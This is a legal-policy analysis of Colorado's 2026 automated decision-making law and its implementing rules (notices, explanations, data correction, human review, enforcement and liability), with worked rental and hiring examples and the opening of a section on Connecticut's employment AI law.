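### What an applicant learns from the posting

The notice in California is much more informative. The table is based on Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two states' rules.

| What a notice before use must include | Colorado | California |
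|---|---|---|
| How to get more information | Yes | Yes |
| Categories of personal data that affect the output | No | Yes |
| Type of output and how the business uses it | No | Yes |
| Whether the output is the only factor | No | Yes |
| The human's role in the decision | No | Yes |
| The right to opt out, where it applies, and what happens instead | No | Yes |
| A statement that retaliation is illegal | No | Yes |

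But California's rules cover far fewer tools and businesses, so Colorado applicants will see more notices with less in them.

Even the instructions for getting more information may not help before a decision. The Act describes that information only in its provision on adverse outcomes, so a landlord could argue that an applicant has no right to it until after a refusal. By then the applicant can no longer avoid the software or correct an old debt in a credit file before the landlord sees the score. An applicant who reads the notice in time can look for another landlord, but the next one may use the same product.

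In July, EPIC (2026) and two other privacy and consumer groups urged the department to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text". The August draft detailed what a business must explain after a refusal but still had no separate rule on what the notice before use must contain. The law firm Seyfarth warned that the rules may require far more compliance work than the statutes suggest, but very little of that extra work concerns this notice.

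Businesses have a fairly good case for a short posting, because most of the detail matters only to applicants the landlord rejects, and they can get it afterwards. SIFMA also warned that duplicate or inconsistent disclosures could confuse consumers who already receive federal notices about credit decisions. Under California's Proposition 65, businesses post so many warnings about chemicals that cause cancer that many people ignore them. People might also ignore a longer notice on every rental application, but one added line saying whether the software can reject people by itself would be unlikely to overwhelm anyone.

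Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups complained about the timetable at the October hearing. Crenshaw wanted the duties under the rules to begin at least twelve months after the department published its final version, and pointed out that the department had not estimated what compliance would cost. The final rules came only six weeks before 1 January, which is very little time to trace a vendor's data sources. Businesses have a weaker case for delaying the notice, because a landlord can put up a sign in an afternoon.

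A public posting has an advantage over a private letter because anyone can read it. A tenants' group could check which Denver landlords use screening software without waiting for a rejection. But the posting doesn't have to name the product, so the group couldn't tell whether ten landlords were relying on the same faulty score.

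## What Colorado owes a person after an adverse decision

When a landlord uses software to turn down an applicant, sections 6-1-1704(3) to 6-1-1705 of the ADMT Act give her rights beyond the notice at the leasing office. She can get an explanation, find out what data the software used, correct errors in that data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. The legislature described these rights briefly and told the attorney general to set the details by rule. In the October draft of the rules, Rule 7 covers explanations and Rule 8 covers personal data and human review. These were Rules 6 and 7 in the August draft, and the final rules of 19 November may differ from both drafts in places.

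### What counts as an adverse outcome

An adverse outcome includes any decision that denies, ends, revokes or materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service, their selection for it or their pay. Examples include a landlord refusing a tenant and an agency cutting someone's heating subsidy. If an employer uses software to pick one of 87 candidates, the other 86 each receive an adverse outcome. Senator Rodriguez's failed 2025 revision would have removed the right to appeal in such cases, but the ADMT Act has no exception for them.

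A higher price or worse terms count as an adverse decision only if they meet the Act's test for affecting access and are materially less favourable than what the business offered to "similarly situated" people. A landlord who charges every tenant a double deposit therefore doesn't have to explain it. If he charges only one tenant double, she usually doesn't know what her neighbours paid, so she relies on him to notice that he treated her worse and to tell her.

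### The explanation due within 30 days

The deployer has 30 days from the decision to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it, a simple way to request more information, and an explanation of their rights. The statute doesn't mention reasons, which the 2024 Act would have required. A landlord could arguably comply by writing that he refused the application mainly because of a screening score, without explaining what lowered the score.

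The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would again require deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and to be specific. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, but citing a credit score and length of employment would. Deployers would also have to disclose the score itself and any fact that triggered an automatic refusal. If the software had inferred something about the person, such as her socioeconomic status from her past jobs and where she lives, they would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it had rejected her because information was missing, they would have to tell her what to supply.

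The US Chamber of Commerce objected to nearly all of this. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that the statute separates a short initial description from the details a person can request later, and that the department had merged the two. The statute's wording partly supports the Chamber, because describing the role of a score differs from explaining why it was low. But the legislature also told the attorney general to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and a letter that attributes a decision to an unexplained score gives them very little such information.

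Consumer groups see the secrecy around automated decisions as the basic problem. In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay told the department that the harm often happens inside a corporate "black box". In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who also commented on the October draft, shows why the reasons matter. Thornhill imagines an employer that tells a rejected applicant it considered "employment information", which the applicant can do nothing with. If the employer instead says its records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant can check the records or argue about what counts as relevant.

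The Chamber's larger worry was that a deployer would break the August rule if it couldn't accurately explain how the software had influenced the decision. Crenshaw said the rule was in effect an explainability mandate that would prohibit any system that can't produce reasons for individual cases. That is a fair description. Some scoring models built on language models can write a fluent reason that has little to do with how they reached the score, and a business that passed that reason on would not be explaining the decision accurately. But federal law has long required lenders to explain refusals based on scoring models, so the mandate would mostly extend a familiar duty to landlords, employers and schools.

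The August draft also required deployers to send the explanation by two methods, such as email and post, if they had two ways of reaching the person. The Chamber wanted one method to be enough. Postage adds up for an employer with thousands of applicants, but a second copy helps people whose spam filter caught the first.

### Asking for more information

Anyone who receives the explanation can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a link in the explanation had to lead directly to this information, at any hour and without an identity check. Requests by post or email had to be answered within ten business days. The Chamber wanted 30 days and pointed out that California allows 45.

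The most contested detail was whether businesses must name their sources. The August draft required them to name each data broker, database, court, school, employer or social media company. If a broker had obtained the data from somewhere else, the business also had to name the original source. The October draft still required names. Crenshaw wanted businesses to disclose only categories of source, such as "public records", and argued that the word "categories" in the statute would be pointless if they had to name every source.

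This argument rests on a misreading of the statute, which requires the "types, categories, and sources of personal data". The word "categories" there describes the data, not the sources. For example, "eviction records" is a category of data, and a county court or a broker is its source. The Chamber's practical objections are stronger. Under the draft, anyone could open the page without proving who they were, so a business would in effect be publishing its list of suppliers. The Chamber feared this would help competitors and hackers.

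Still, naming only a category would be nearly useless to someone with a false record. A tenant told only that her landlord used "public records" would have to guess which of dozens of brokers confused her with someone else. The Chamber's version would leave the kind of gap that EPIC and its partners asked the department to close.

### Seeing and correcting the data

Read literally, the ADMT Act entitles a person only to "instructions" for requesting her data and correcting what is factually incorrect or materially inaccurate, consistent with the Colorado Privacy Act. The Privacy Act generally covers only businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Colorado consumers a year, or 25,000 if they also make money from selling data. When a person asks for a correction, the ADMT Act lifts some of the Privacy Act's other exceptions, including the one for job applicants and employees, but not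 the size threshold. A landlord with three flats could therefore argue that he must give an applicant the instructions but doesn't have to give her the data or correct it. The department's drafts avoid this odd result by treating access and correction as rights against every deployer.

If the person asks, the deployer would have to hand over the specific data about them that went into the decision and the resulting score, rank or prediction. It would have 45 days to act on the request. The October draft added that if the deployer doesn't hold the data, it would have 15 days to list every third party that does, what each one has, and how the person can exercise their rights with each.

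The Chamber opposed both requirements. Crenshaw argued that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates, which would help fraudsters and competitors. He asked that deployers reveal only the categories of data behind a score. One applicant's score reveals almost nothing about a model, though a company that collected thousands of scores could learn something. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules already require businesses to disclose the specific output. Companies operating in both states will therefore have to reveal many scores anyway. The Chamber also wanted the deadline for the list extended from 15 days to 45, and wanted deployers to name only the company that had supplied the data directly. The longer deadline seems reasonable for a bank with many vendors, but a landlord with one screening company probably wouldn't need it.

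The ADMT Act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A tenant can have a false eviction record removed from her file, but she can't demand that the landlord change her score from 41 to 80. The department repeated this limit in the October draft at the Chamber's urging. Thornhill's comment usefully separates correcting a wrong fact from challenging a business's reliance on a score, since the correction right helps only with the first. If every fact is right but the model treats a gap in rental history as a sign of bad character, the person has to ask for human review.

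Correcting a fact can still change the score indirectly. Under the August draft, the person could ask the deployer to reconsider, which meant repeating the decision process with the corrected data and sending her the result. If the deployer had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, her statement that it was wrong would be enough proof.

Under the August draft, deployers had to suspend the adverse outcome "where possible" while they corrected data or carried out a review. Crenshaw warned that this could delay hiring and force lenders to leave refusals open, and that someone could keep a decision suspended indefinitely by filing repeated correction requests. Limiting repeat requests would solve the second problem with little harm to honest applicants. The first is harder to solve because a suspension helps the applicant most when it burdens the business most,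 such as when a flat or a job has to stay empty.

### What makes a human review meaningful

The person can also ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must meet four conditions:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in conducting such reviews
- not "default to the system output"
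- have enough information to understand what the output was for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it

The conditions are demanding for a law with so few other duties. A recruiter who opens the file, sees a score of 38 and clicks "confirm" fails at least two of them. The August draft was stricter. It required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. The reviewer also had to have subject knowledge in proportion to the harm, training in objectivity, and protection from retaliation and from pressure by senior managers. The draft banned the use of ADMT to assist in the review.

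Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision. But the statute's definition also includes the primary evidence, information about the system, and a ban on defaulting to its output. The Chamber is right, however, that the department added the requirements of independence and protection from retaliation. Its objection that small firms lack a second qualified person is weaker, since the draft required an independent reviewer only where feasible. In October the Chamber complained that the new Rule 8.7 was still more prescriptive than the statute.

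The ban on software assistance was probably a mistake. It conflicts with another part of the August draft, which allowed a reviewer who suspected a malfunction to fix the system and run it again. A reviewer with 400 pages of bank statements might reasonably use software to find the rent payments, and the Chamber argued that a review need not be "exclusively human" to be meaningful. The second program could repeat the first one's error, and the reviewer could accept it. A rule that kept the original scoring system's conclusions from influencing the reviewer's judgment would address this risk better than a complete ban.

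The Chamber also had a good point about the August draft's statement that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. A careless reader could take this to mean that a reviewer who agrees with the software has done a poor job, but a careful review will confirm the result when the software was right.

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

The legislature required a review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, and did not define the phrase. It did not put this limit on the right to correct data. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed factors to weigh, including the harm to the person and whether it can be undone, the value of looking at the evidence, the size of the deployer, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The draft required the deployer to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. For a "severe and irreversible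 denial of a basic human need", it presumed that a review was reasonable unless the deployer could show that a review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the outcome.

The draft's examples treat housing as a basic need. In one, a property company's software recommends not renewing a low-income tenant's lease because of past violations, although an investigation had cleared her of some of them. The reviewer has to consider that evidence, because running the software again on the same records would repeat the mistake. When a customer asks for a review after being refused a store card, the reviewer only has to check that the system worked and applied the credit-score threshold, not examine the evidence behind the refusal. This takes little effort and is sensible for a store card, but it's hard to reconcile with the statutory condition that the reviewer consider primary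 evidence.

The Chamber wanted a definition of "basic human need" that did not automatically include employment, and warned the department against reducing the limit to a shift in the burden of proof. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay worried instead about provisions that let businesses avoid responsibility, although EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step. A right that depends on what a business finds reasonable could easily be such a provision. Without the burden of proof and the presumption, an employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could avoid reviews just by declaring that they would cost too much.

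Under the August draft, the deployer had to acknowledge a request for review within 10 days, finish the review within 45, and then tell the person its decision and how her evidence affected it. It also had to record who the reviewer was, what evidence they had and how they justified the decision. The Chamber wanted an extension for complicated cases, and fewer records because lawyers could use them against the business in later lawsuits. Their usefulness in lawsuits may be a good reason to keep the records, because it is otherwise difficult to tell a careful review from a quick approval.

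In California, by contrast, a business must generally let people opt out of automated decisions in advance or appeal to a human afterwards, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that assess ability and don't unlawfully discriminate.

### When a federal notice is enough

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders that refuse an applicant to give specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, any lender, landlord or employer that turns someone down because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau or a tenant-screening company, must name the agency and explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

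An ordinary federal notice does not qualify as the combined notice that the ADMT Act lets creditors send, because federal law does not require a lender to disclose that software influenced the decision, identify the product and its developer, or offer a human review. A lender can usually add these with a short statement and a link. But some decisions, such as sending a credit card debt to collections, may not require a federal notice at all, in which case the lender must write a separate one for Colorado.

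AFSA (2026), the consumer lenders' association, complained that the Act did not do enough to avoid duplicating federal law. The Chamber wanted the department to accept a lender's federal notice as compliance on its own. Law360 reported that business groups, including some from banking, were still raising possible conflicts with existing laws at the October hearing. The complaint about duplication is fair for the reasons for refusing credit, which lenders already have to give, but not for human review, because federal credit law has no equivalent right.

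The August draft was more lenient to businesses than the statute in one respect. It extended the combined notice to landlords and employers and let them omit the description of the software's role, which the statute requires. They had to add only instructions for getting more information and an explanation of rights. A landlord's notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not have to explain the refusal, so the applicant might learn which company had screened her but not what it had found. The department's detailed rules on reasons would therefore have covered tenants whose landlord scored them in-house but left out many whose landlord bought a report, even though purchased reports are a common way for another person's record to end up in someone's file.

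### A rental refusal on 11 January 2027

Suppose a woman applies for a flat in Denver, and the landlord's screening software scores her 41 out of 100. He refuses everyone below 60, so he turns her down on 11 January 2027. Her score is low because the screening company has confused her with another woman of the same name who was evicted in 2023.

The table shows how long the process could take if the landlord uses all the time the drafts allow and the applicant replies to everything the day it arrives. The first column of dates applies if the landlord sends the full explanation described in the August draft, and the second applies if he sends a federal notice with Colorado's links added.

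| Step | Full explanation | Federal notice with links |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 11 January | 11 January |
| Written notice | 10 February | 10 February |
| Software's name, developer and data sources, by link | 10 February | 10 February |
| List of other companies holding the data, if the landlord does not | 25 February | 25 February |
| Copy of her data, including the score | not needed | 27 March |
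| She asks for correction and human review | 10 February | 27 March |
| Landlord acknowledges the request for review | 20 February | 6 April |
| Landlord finishes the correction and the review | 27 March | 11 May |

She learns from the full explanation that she scored 41, that the landlord automatically refuses scores below 60, and that an eviction record lowered her score. She knows at once that the record is wrong. With the federal notice, she has to request her data before she can find the eviction, and that request can take another 45 days. The Chamber's proposal to keep reasons and scores out of the first letter would have the same effect.

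To correct the record, she sends a copy of her driving licence, which shows a different date of birth from the evicted woman's. The screening report may be the landlord's only evidence that she was evicted, and it is debatable whether a report counts as evidence for itself. If it doesn't count, the August draft would have him accept her word. He then has the software score her again without the eviction, and she gets 78. In the human review, someone other than the landlord, if he has anyone, checks the court record and her proof of past rent payments, and can approve her whatever the new score is.

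She should also dispute the record with the screening company. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the company usually has 30 days to investigate, so a dispute filed on 10 February should be over by about 12 March. The August draft required the landlord to correct the data only in his own systems, so without a dispute, the screening company could send the same eviction to the next landlord. Federal law doesn't make the first landlord reconsider, so she needs Colorado's process for that.

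### Where the process can fail

The landlord might decide that the score did not materially influence the refusal and claim, for example, that he had read her references first and disliked them. He would then send no explanation under the ADMT Act, and by 10 February she would have no way of knowing whether he owed her one. The state's presumption should make his claim hard to defend if he refuses everyone below 60, but it helps her only if someone investigates. She can't sue under the Act, and the attorney general must usually give the landlord time to fix the violation before taking action. The landlord must still send her the federal notice if the screening report played any part in his decision.

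The landlord or the screening company might also withhold information as a trade secret. The landlord must tell her that he has withheld something, but the statute doesn't require him to justify it to her. If he withholds only how much weight the model gives to evictions, she can still correct the record. If he also withholds the score and the reasons, she may not know there is anything to correct. The eviction itself should be difficult to withhold as a trade secret, since it is a court record. But a careless vendor can cause the same problem without claiming a trade secret, because the landlord can leave out details the vendor never gave him.

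A landlord with three flats has a better argument against the review. He has no staff, no training in assessing evidence and nobody independent to ask. The applicant he rejected would answer that housing is a basic human need, that checking a date of birth takes five minutes, and that the burden of proof is his. He could reply that the refusal wasn't severe or irreversible because she can rent elsewhere. The statute's limit applies to both the review and reconsideration, so if he wins, she might get her record corrected but not get a new decision.

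The landlord's strongest argument would be that he has already let the flat to someone else. The August draft allowed a business to rebut the presumption by showing that a review couldn't change the outcome, and it required him to hold the flat only "where possible". He could rely on both provisions if he signed a lease with another tenant on 12 January, almost a month before he has to send the first applicant any explanation. The ADMT Act doesn't require him to offer her the next flat that becomes free.

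## Enforcement, penalties and liability in Colorado

If a landlord rejects a tenant without explaining why, she can't sue him under the ADMT Act. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties, so she can complain to that office or, if she has evidence of discrimination, sue under older laws. The legislature was lenient about missing notices, which businesses can usually fix without punishment. It was somewhat tougher on discrimination, expressly allowing software companies to be sued for it.

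### One office and its penalties

Section 6-1-1706 makes any violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can therefore subpoena records, ask a court to order a business to comply, and seek civil penalties. District attorneys can normally enforce the Consumer Protection Act too, and consumers can sue under it, but neither can do so for these violations because the attorney general has exclusive authority over them. According to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Law Enforcement, Liability, and Exceptions*, any part of the Consumer Protection Act that conflicts with that authority does not apply.

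The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to the online compliance guide *Colorado AI Act*. The guide describes the 2024 Act, but both that Act and the 2026 law take their penalties from the Consumer Protection Act. Each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, so an employer that fails to explain its decisions to 77 rejected applicants could in theory owe $1.54 million.

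The ADMT Act states twice that it creates no new private right of action. It also preserves existing remedies, including those for defective products and other deceptive practices. If a landlord falsely tells applicants that he uses no software, they might be able to sue him over the lie, but not over the missing notice.

### Sixty days to fix a violation

If the attorney general's office thinks a business can cure a violation, it must send a notice and allow 60 days for the cure before suing. Suppose a landlord had to explain to an applicant by 1 March 2028 why he refused to rent to her, but he didn't, and he receives a notice on 1 June. If he sends the explanation on 31 July, five months late, he apparently owes nothing, although another tenant has probably been living in the flat since spring.

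The working group's March draft would have let the attorney general ask a court to prevent future violations even after a business had cured the original one. The enacted text allows a lawsuit if the business fails to cure, which seems to rule out such a request after a cure.

The Act doesn't define what counts as curing a violation. A landlord can send a letter late, but he can't give advance notice of software that has already scored someone. The attorney general could treat a missing advance notice as incurable and sue at once, or could accept a new sign in the leasing office as a cure.

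The office can also skip the cure period if it can show that a business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. "Repeatedly" is hard to apply to software, because one wrong setting can leave 5,000 people without an explanation in an afternoon. Crenshaw, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to limit both words to systemic or uncorrected noncompliance and exclude isolated errors. That wouldn't settle whether the wrong setting counts as a repeated violation, since an error that affects every applicant is arguably systemic.

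If the office discovers a violation during a lawsuit, a court may reduce the penalty for a business that fixes it within 60 days of written notice.

All these provisions expire on 1 January 2030. Until then, the attorney general must report on enforcement each January, starting in 2028, at the Department of Law's annual accountability hearing before legislators. The report must include the number of lawsuits filed and completed against developers and deployers, cure periods offered and missed, and violations for which no cure was possible. It doesn't have to include the number of complaints, so legislators may be unable to tell whether businesses are complying or the attorney general's office is too busy to check.

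The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, so both expire together. The Act calls for a report in January 2028 and "every year thereafter", but there will be only two reports unless legislators extend the subsection. They probably didn't intend this. The figures would be especially useful after 2030, when businesses lose their right to a warning and legislators might want to know whether that made any difference.

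### Sixteen hours a week

Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 16 hours a week. That is less than the maximum penalty for three violations. The office had to draft rules, read comments and hold a hearing in the first half of the budget year, and in the second half it has to monitor landlords, lenders, employers and schools across the state. It will almost certainly have to borrow staff from elsewhere in the department to bring a serious case.

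Lack of information may be a bigger problem than lack of money. Without the 2024 Act's reports of discrimination, the office depends largely on complaints, and people who received no notice may not know they have grounds to complain. Staff can subpoena the records that deployers must keep for three years, but they need a reason to pick a particular business. They could easily check websites and leasing offices for missing public notices. Missing explanations are much harder to spot, because businesses give explanations only to the people they turn down.

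### How the attorney general made the rules

The Colorado Attorney General's office took informal comments until 13 July, according to its rulemaking page, and filed its first draft on 11 August. Comments meant to influence the next version were due by 4 September. The Colorado Department of Law had promised to post any revisions by 23 September, but its interim draft is dated 6 October, 20 days before the public hearing on 26 October, when written comments also closed.

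Staney reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November, 43 days before the Act's duties begin. No other published account of the adoption had appeared by early December, so the date is somewhat uncertain.

The bill does not make the Act's 1 January effective date depend on the attorney general finishing the rules by then, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) says it does. If the attorney general had missed the deadline, landlords would still have owed tenants an explanation but would have had less guidance on what to put in it.

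### The request for a year's grace

The Chamber proposed two alternatives to the twelve-month delay Crenshaw had requested: an enforcement grace period or staged dates for different duties. The October draft kept the 1 January date. In a cover letter that Crenshaw quotes, the department offered only an assurance that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while businesses came into compliance.

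The department probably couldn't have granted the whole request, because the legislature wrote 1 January 2027 into the statute and an agency can't postpone a statute by rule. The department could perhaps have delayed the requirements that its own rules add, such as the duty to name each source of data. Crenshaw seems to have anticipated this answer, since the Chamber asked the department, if it lacked the power, to admit this on the record and write its promise into the rules.

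The Chamber also wanted a cost estimate. Colorado law lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed rule, but only within five days of its publication in the state register.

Crenshaw was right that the letter gives businesses little to plan around. It doesn't define "egregious" or bind the attorney general's office, and Weiser leaves in January. Businesses already have better protection. The order in xAI's case prevents action over violations in at least the first weeks of 2027, and the cure period should cover most first offences until 2030. Businesses that break the law intentionally can't count on a cure period, and the letter adds little to the protection the Act already gives everyone else.

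### A gap in the rulemaking power

The attorney general may have adopted some of the rules under a power that was not yet in force. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but section 5 of the bill brought a few provisions into force as soon as Polis signed it, including the powers to write rules on explanations, correction and human review. In what looks like a numbering mistake, section 5 also lists section 6-1-1706(6), which preserves the ability to add parties to a lawsuit and was not urgently needed in May, but omits section 6-1-1706(5), which contains the general power to write rules.

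The mistake matters because only the general power expressly covers the meaning of "materially influence". The contested presumption about scores and rankings depends most on that power, and the rules on developers' documents probably depend on it too. A business could challenge the presumption by arguing that the attorney general had no authority to adopt it in November.

The Colorado Department of Law also relied on section 6-1-108(1) of the Consumer Protection Act, which lets the attorney general write rules needed to administer that law. This power does not depend on the new Act. The department relied on the rulemaking section of the 2024 Act too, citing it alongside the new general power in its statement of legal authority.

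The House's amendment did not close the gap that the Senate had opened, so on a literal reading the 2024 Act, though repealed, has been in force since 30 June and remains so until January. Hardly anyone seems to have taken this reading seriously. Zweifel-Keegan calls the Act "never implemented", and the order in xAI's case has blocked its enforcement since April.

A challenge to the new rules would probably fail. The Consumer Protection Act power is broad, the rules apply from the day the missing power takes effect, and the department could adopt them again in 2027. A judge might still doubt that a power to implement the 2024 Act supports a presumption about a test that wasn't in that Act. If a court struck down the presumption, the rules on explanations and human review should survive. The August draft from the Colorado Attorney General (2026) included a severability clause, meant to keep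 the other rules in force if a court invalidates one.

### Who is liable when software discriminates

A landlord who posts every notice and answers every request complies with the ADMT Act even if his software rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others. Under section 6-1-1707, that disparity is left to lawsuits under existing state law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, which covers employment and housing among other areas. In such a lawsuit, the landlord can't defend himself by blaming the software or citing his notices.

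Under this section, a developer or deployer "may be held liable" for discrimination in a decision that covered ADMT materially influenced. It isn't certain how much this helps people who want to sue developers, because a developer could argue that the word "may" preserves only the liability it already had, which might be none.

A rejected applicant would reply that the legislature would have had no reason to write detailed limits on developers' liability if developers weren't liable. Her reading seems better, but a court will have to decide. A similar question has come up under federal law. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its software.

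A developer is liable only if the customer used the software in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A company that advertises its product to recruiters can therefore still be liable even if its terms of service ban using the product for hiring decisions.

The software must also have materially influenced the decision. Because the attorney general's rules interpret the same phrase, applicants may try to use the state's presumption in their own lawsuits, but the Act doesn't settle whether they can.

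The Act's exemption for health organisations covers sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706 but not the liability section. A hospital that owes its patients almost no notices could therefore still face a discrimination claim over software that decides who gets treatment. But the exemption also covers the section that defines "covered ADMT", so a court would first have to decide what the term means for a hospital.

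### Contracts that shift the blame

The Act voids indemnity clauses that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's breaches of Colorado discrimination law. Companies can still buy insurance against these claims.

A developer can keep its indemnity for uses it never intended or sold only if it has given customers the documents the Act requires. Keeping that indemnity may be a better reason to write the documents carefully than the risk of a penalty, which a developer has 60 days to avoid.

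The ban doesn't mention federal discrimination law, so a contract can apparently still make a small employer cover its vendor's damages under a federal claim. A rejected applicant will often have both federal and state claims, and large vendors will presumably redraft their contracts to require this. The Act also restricts few other commercial terms, so a vendor could charge more for software used in hiring.

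### Dividing an award of $100,000

Suppose a hospital uses a vendor's software to rank applicants for a nursing job, and the software marks down graduates of a women's college. One of them sues the hospital and the vendor under Colorado law, and a court awards her $100,000. The court finds the vendor 60% at fault for training the model on biased hiring records and the hospital 40% at fault for ignoring instructions to monitor the results. These figures are invented, and the Act gives courts no formula for the split.

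| Situation | Hospital pays | Vendor pays | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital used the software as the vendor intended | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| The contract makes the hospital cover the vendor's share | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| The vendor is bankrupt and uninsured | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| The vendor never intended or sold the software for hiring | Probably $100,000 | $0 | Probably $100,000 |

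When the August 2025 deal collapsed, consumer groups gave up joint liability, which would have let the applicant in the bankruptcy case collect the vendor's $60,000 from the hospital. The ADMT Act creates no joint liability beyond what existing law permits, and Colorado has generally made each defendant pay only its own share since 1986. Many AI vendors are young companies, so the difference could matter fairly often.

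In the last case, the hospital could argue that the vendor's biased training still caused part of the harm. If a court agreed but the Act shielded the vendor, the applicant might lose that part of her award.

The rejected applicant would be wise to sue both the hospital and the software vendor from the start. If she sues only the hospital, it can blame the vendor for as much as possible, and she may be unable to recover the vendor's share. The Act's notices help her because she can ask the hospital who made the software.

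### What the state lost with the duty of care

Davis Polk counts the duty of reasonable care among the most controversial parts of the 2024 Act. The duty was valuable mainly because it would have let the state act against a careless developer without waiting for a victim to prove discrimination. Under the ADMT Act, the attorney general can't act against a developer for carelessness, however serious, if its documents meet the Act's requirements.

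The repeal also removed a defence for businesses that found and fixed discrimination themselves. The ADMT Act has no equivalent, so businesses have one less reason to test their systems. Testing can now even disadvantage a developer, because the developer must tell customers about any bias it finds and the results may later help someone sue.

The division of fault should correct this to some extent. A court might well assign a larger share of the $100,000 to a vendor that never checked its model than to one that checked and warned the hospital. A sensible vendor will know this and test its model anyway, particularly if its insurer asks. But a court divides fault only after an applicant has suspected discrimination, found a lawyer and obtained figures on how the software scored hundreds of other people.

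## Connecticut's rules on AI in hiring, firing and layoffs

Like Colorado, Connecticut leaves discrimination by software to lawsuits and lets only its attorney general enforce the duty to give notice. But Public Act 26-15 regulates automated decisions only in employment, and it requires almost all disclosure before the decision. A job applicant in Connecticut should learn more before a decision than one in Colorado, but she has no right to an explanation if the employer rejects her.

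### Which tools and decisions count

Section 7 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines "automated employment-related decision technology" (employment decision tools for short) as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this is narrower than Colorado's 2024 Act, which covered outputs merely capable of altering a decision.

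Read strictly, the definition covers only people whose result the tool changed. If a recruiter would have rejected a nurse anyway, her score of 38 out of 100 didn't change the result, so the definition doesn't cover her. But the hospital has to give notice before it decides, when it can't know whose result the score will change, so a careful employer will notify everyone. An employer that notifies nobody can later argue that its recruiters made up their own minds. Colorado's attorney general can answer that argument with a presumption. Connecticut's attorney general has no such presumption, and sections 7 to 12 give nobody the power to write rules, so a court will have to decide what "meaningfully" means.

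The Act covers decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, to renew their employment, or to select them for training or an apprenticeship. It also covers decisions about tenure and the terms, privileges or conditions of a job, which should include pay. The enacted list doesn't mention recruiting, so an employer can probably use software to choose who sees a job advertisement without telling anyone.

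The law excludes minor changes to someone's tasks, hours or assignments, and all decisions about workplace health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. A supermarket can therefore let software set next week's shifts without providing a notice. It is less clear whether a notice is required if the software cuts a cashier from 35 hours a week to 12. That is hardly a minor change, but the exclusion for scheduling has no size limit.

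Monitoring can still lead to a decision the Act covers. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the Act doesn't regulate managing work, but it does regulate judging people, even when the data came from exempt monitoring. For example, a warehouse can count how many parcels each worker packs without giving notice under the Act. If the software then recommends dismissing the slowest packers and managers follow the recommendation, the employer must give those workers notice first.

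Spreadsheets, databases and other everyday software are exempt only if they don't make or materially influence an employment decision. The Act also exempts systems whose use is incidental to a decision, and statistics that nobody relied on. It doesn't exempt small employers. CBIA, the state's main business lobby, complained in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that it doesn't exempt particular industries either.

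### What an employer must disclose before deciding

If an employer uses an employment decision tool that is meant to interact with applicants or staff, such as a chatbot that conducts first interviews, it must tell them in plain language that they are dealing with such a tool, unless a reasonable person would find this obvious. An applicant may well realise that she is talking to a chatbot but not that it is scoring her, so the employer should probably mention the scoring. A chatbot that only books interviews isn't an employment decision tool.

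Whether or not the tool interacts with anyone, the employer must also give each affected applicant or employee a written notice before the decision. It has six items:

- that the employer has deployed an employment decision tool
- the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision
- the tool's trade name
- the categories of personal data the tool will analyse, and how it will assess them in reaching a decision
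- the sources of that data
- contact information for the employer

The fourth item could be the most useful, depending on how much detail employers give. A hospital might write that its software compares each applicant's work history with the job description. If it instead wrote that the software gives most weight to recent ward experience and deducts points for gaps, an applicant could explain a gap before it was counted against her. The Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

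Connecticut employers must provide the notice "to such employee or applicant", so a sign in the lobby probably isn't enough, though it can satisfy Colorado's law. The Act sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision, so a recruitment website could show the notice just above the "submit" button and reject the applicant ten seconds later. These sections also don't require the employer to keep a copy of the notice, so by 2029 it may be difficult to prove what applicants saw in 2027.

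### Vendors, trade secrets and contracts

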